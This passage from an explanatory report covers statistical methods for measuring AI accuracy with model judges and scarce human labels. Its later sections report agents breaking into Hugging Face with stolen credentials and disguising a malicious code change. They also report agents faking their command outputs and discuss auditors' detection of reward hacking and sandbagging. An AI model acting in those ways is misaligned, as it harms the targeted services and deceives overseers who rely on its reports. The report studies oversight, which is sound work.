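A fall in t makes the reported figure too low, and a rise in f makes it too high. Errors in t matter more for stronger models, because more of their work is correct. For a model that is right 95% of the time, a small error in t shifts the figure 19 times as much as an equal error in f.

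Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result, which shows that the easy-task rates don't apply to the hard tasks. For example, it would give an accuracy of 107% if the judge passed 95% of the hard answers. But every result in the table looks plausible, so the problem can't be spotted this way there.

### Error rates known only within bounds

A small human-labelled sample gives only a range for each error rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses these ranges as limits. Its method looks for the values of a, t and f that make all the human and judge verdicts most probable, while keeping t and f within their ranges. Without these limits, a fit to very few human labels can produce implausible error rates.

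For example, suppose people identify 40 incorrect answers and the judge had passed 8 of them. Shen and colleagues' rule then gives a range for f of about 14% to 29%. With t = 0.9 and q = 0.62, the true accuracy would be between 54% and 63%. If the judge had passed 80 out of 400 incorrect answers, the ranges would narrow to 18–22% for f and 59–61% for accuracy. These are 75% intervals, so each has a one in four chance of missing the true rate.

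The researchers tested the method on a classifier of toxic comments and on a chatbot that sometimes gave unsafe replies. The limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, which makes a typical error about 5% smaller. The limits helped most when there were few human labels.

They also proved that assuming slightly wrong error rates leaves a bias that more data does not remove. Limits that exclude the true rates can cause the same problem, so limits are most useful when human labels are scarce. The method also does not solve the problem of easier work, because its limits come from a sample of the same work that developers want to measure. Shen and colleagues leave the transfer of error rates between tasks to future work.

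### How many human labels a judge can save

Developers can also correct the judge's pass rate without estimating t and f separately. They take its pass rate on the unchecked answers, add the human pass rate on the checked answers, and subtract the judge's pass rate on those same answers. If the judge passes 62% of 10,000 unchecked answers, and people pass 61 of a random sample of 100 other answers while the judge passes 64 of them, the estimate is 62 + (61 − 64) = 59%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

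Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many human labels such methods can save. If ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts, n human labels plus any number of judge verdicts are at most as informative as n / (1 − ρ²) human labels alone. In the example with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, ρ² is about 0.5, so 100 human labels plus unlimited judge verdicts are about as informative as 200 human labels alone, even though the judge assesses 86% of the answers correctly.

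Their main result is that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it evaluates. Such a judge can save at most half of the human labels.

An example shows why. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts on them.

| The judge's 100 wrong verdicts | What 100 human checks are worth with the judge's help |
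|---|---|
| It rejects 100 correct answers and catches every incorrect one | 180 checks |
| It rejects 50 correct answers and passes 50 incorrect ones | 125 checks |
| It passes all 100 incorrect answers and rejects nothing | 100 checks |

Even in the best case, half of the 200 answers that the judge rejects are correct. In the worst case, the judge passes every answer and saves no labels, yet it still agrees with the truth 90% of the time. A high agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge will save human work.

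The proof assumes that verdicts are pass or fail, that people check a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased. The limit also doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. With prediction-powered inference, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to three quarters.

In tests on MMLU exam questions, the value of a human label stayed below two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below two on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, with GPT-4 as the judge. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the value, but it stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the model it judged. These models are now old, but the theorem does not depend on the choice of models.

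Without human checks, a model used as a judge can rank a flawed model above a perfect one. Suppose the judge gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and the other 20% wrong, and grades other models by how often they agree with it. A model that answers the same 80% correctly and half of the rest has a true accuracy of 90%. It shares the judge's mistakes on the remaining 10%, so the judge scores it at 90%. A perfect model disagrees with the judge on every question the judge gets wrong, so it scores only 80%. Without further assumptions, a judge that is right 95% of the time can reliably rank only models whose true accuracies differ by more than 10 percentage points. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts far less than 95% of the time.

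Developers can also get more information from each attempt they grade by giving models part of a worked solution as a hint. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), these hints widened the differences between models while mostly keeping their order. One attempt per problem with a hint ranked very similar models as accurately as five attempts without one. But the hints usually require a correct solution to each problem, so the method is little help on problems that nobody can solve.

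### Experts who can only rule out an answer

A cardiologist may be sure that an illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial judgements, which they call complementary labels.

Suppose each question has K options, and an expert rules out one of the K − 1 wrong options, chosen at random. When the model answers wrongly, there is a 1 in K − 1 chance that its answer is the ruled-out option. When it answers correctly, there is no such chance. If m is how often the model chose the ruled-out option, then

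m = (1 − a) / (K − 1), so a = 1 − (K − 1)m

With four options and m = 0.05, the model's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.85.

To make the choice random, Yin and colleagues propose giving each option to a different specialist. For each question, a program picks one specialist at random and asks only whether their option is the answer. A "yes" identifies the correct answer and a "no" rules out one option. If specialists could choose which option to rule out, they might pick absurd ones that no model would select. Then m would be zero and the formula would give an accuracy of 100%.

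The specialists' mistakes also affect the estimate. If each specialist rejects their own option 4% of the time when it is correct, the estimate in the example falls from 85% to about 82%.

Ruling out an option gives less information than naming the right one, so people have to label more questions to get the same precision. With K options and accuracy a, they need 1 + (K − 2)/a times as many labels. That is about 3.4 times as many with four options and an accuracy of 85%, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

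Yin and colleagues tested the method mainly with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The table shows its estimated accuracy on three sets of questions, averaged over three runs. The first two columns of estimates each use 300 labels, or 120 for GPQA. The combined estimate adds K − 1 ruled-out options for every full label.

| Questions | Full labels | Ruled-out options | Combined | All available answers |
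|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 78.3% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| MedQA, medicine | 92.9% | 92.7% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| GPQA, difficult science | 64.2% | 59.2% | 65.1% | 59.5% |

The averages for ruled-out options are close to the values in the last column, but individual runs varied a lot. On MMLU-Pro, the standard error was about 8 points, compared with 2.4 for full labels. The researchers generated the ruled-out options from known answers, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but do not test whether real specialists are reliable.

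They also used these scores to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining several model calls. The resulting systems beat human-designed ones on three tests. This comparison somewhat favours the automatically found systems, because the researchers tried both the corrected and uncorrected scores and reported whichever worked better.

The method needs questions with a fixed list of answers. A long-term policy plan has no such list, but Yin and colleagues suggest that some open problems have something close to one. For example, engineers who cannot find the cause of a software failure may each be able to rule out their own part of the program.

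### Choosing which cases to check

Developers who want to measure how often the judge is wrong can have people check a random sample of cases. Developers who want to correct individual verdicts can have people concentrate on cases where the judge's verdict is uncertain.

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts. It is confident about 800, of which 5% are wrong, and unsure about 200, of which 40% are wrong. Its overall error rate is 12%. The table compares three ways to use 100 human checks.

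| Checks | Errors that people correct, on average | Standard error of the estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 12 | 3.2 points |
| 64 confident verdicts, 36 unsure ones | 18 | 2.7 points |
| 100 unsure verdicts | 40 | No estimate for the confident verdicts |

Checking only unsure verdicts corrects the most errors but misses the 40 errors among the confident ones. To measure the overall error rate, people can check a random sample from each group and weight the results by group size. The estimate is most precise when almost two thirds of the checks go to confident verdicts, because there are four times as many of them, even though they are wrong less often.

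In 2025, Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that people and an AI rater together checked facts in AI outputs better than either did alone when the AI's confidence determined whose rating counted. They also found that people relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, but less so when it showed only search results and evidence. People whose checks are meant to measure an AI judge's errors should therefore give their verdicts before seeing the judge's.

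Shen and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, improved measurement by sorting outputs into equal groups by the judge's confidence. They estimated error rates separately for each group and gave more human labels to the groups whose labels were more uncertain. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 23% on toxic comments and more than 30% on unsafe replies, compared with about 9% without the groups.

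### When AI agents read most of the records

An investigation in August 2026 shows how hard it can be to check an AI's reading. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had worked together to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

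The team had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take one person about 50 hours to read. They had six days at OpenAI, so agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and picked out passages for people to inspect.

METR (2026) lists this dependence among the investigation's main limitations. The researchers tried to spot-check the agents' work, but individual messages were hard to understand out of context, and the agents had produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The team took a long time to notice some of these errors.

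The reading agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the reading agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it misled them, although they did not notice it lying in its analysis.

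Wijk and colleagues found some parts of the work much easier to check, including whether their records were complete. They drew 100 random messages that the attacking agents had sent each other and had an AI agent search for the source of each. It found the exact action behind 93 and the likely sender of another 6. A person can confirm such a match by looking at the passage. The true share of traceable messages could be as low as about 95%, but that was enough to show that the records covered most of the activity.

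The team also had to reconstruct when each action took place. In an automatic test on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the correct time. But the known times were often close together, which made estimating easy, and the worst error was about nine hours. The researchers therefore also asked OpenAI for the correct times of 20 sampled actions, including actions between the known times, which the automatic test had covered poorly. Their estimates for the sample were accurate to within a few minutes.

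No comparable check was practical for the most important findings. AI classifiers found 96 records in which agents had faked the output of their own commands, but the researchers knew of cases the classifiers had missed, so they treat 96 as a minimum. To estimate how many more there were, people would have to read a random sample of the unflagged records. Even if they read 100 and found no faking, up to 3% of the remaining 1,200 or so, about 36 records, could still contain it. Each long record takes 50 hours or more to read, so that check could take thousands of hours.

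Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how well models find misbehaviour in agent records that people had already labelled. When the models flagged 5% of innocent records, the best ones caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging. They conclude that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching every case.

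When misbehaviour is rare, even the estimate of its share requires knowing the false-alarm rate very accurately. Suppose 200 of 10,000 records contain sandbagging. An auditor that catches 80% of them and falsely flags 5% of the others will flag 650 records, including 490 that contain none. If the developer knows both rates, the correction formula still gives the right share, 2%. But if the true false-alarm rate is 6% and the developer assumes 5%, the estimate rises to 3.3%. The catch rate may also be different for models that sandbag unprompted, because many of the labelled cases came from models that researchers had told to underperform.

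### Cases that nobody can judge

These methods depend on people being able to judge the cases they sample. Suppose they can judge 80% of a random sample and find that the model got 75% of those cases right. Its overall accuracy could be between 60%, if it failed every case they could not judge, and 80%, if it got them all right. A larger sample would make the 75% estimate more precise but would not remove the 20-point gap. Assuming that the other cases are similar would probably overstate the model's ability, because the hardest cases are the ones people are most likely to be unable to judge. If people can judge none of the sample, the possible range is 0% to 100%.

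Human checks do not reveal sandbagging either, because people would rightly mark a deliberately wrong answer as wrong.

The problem is harder to notice when people think they can judge the work but make systematic errors. The corrections remove the difference between the judge's verdicts and people's verdicts, but they leave people's own errors in the estimate. If a model is right 60% of the time and people accept all of its correct work and 30% of its incorrect work, they will approve 72% of its work, and the corrected estimate will also settle at 72%.
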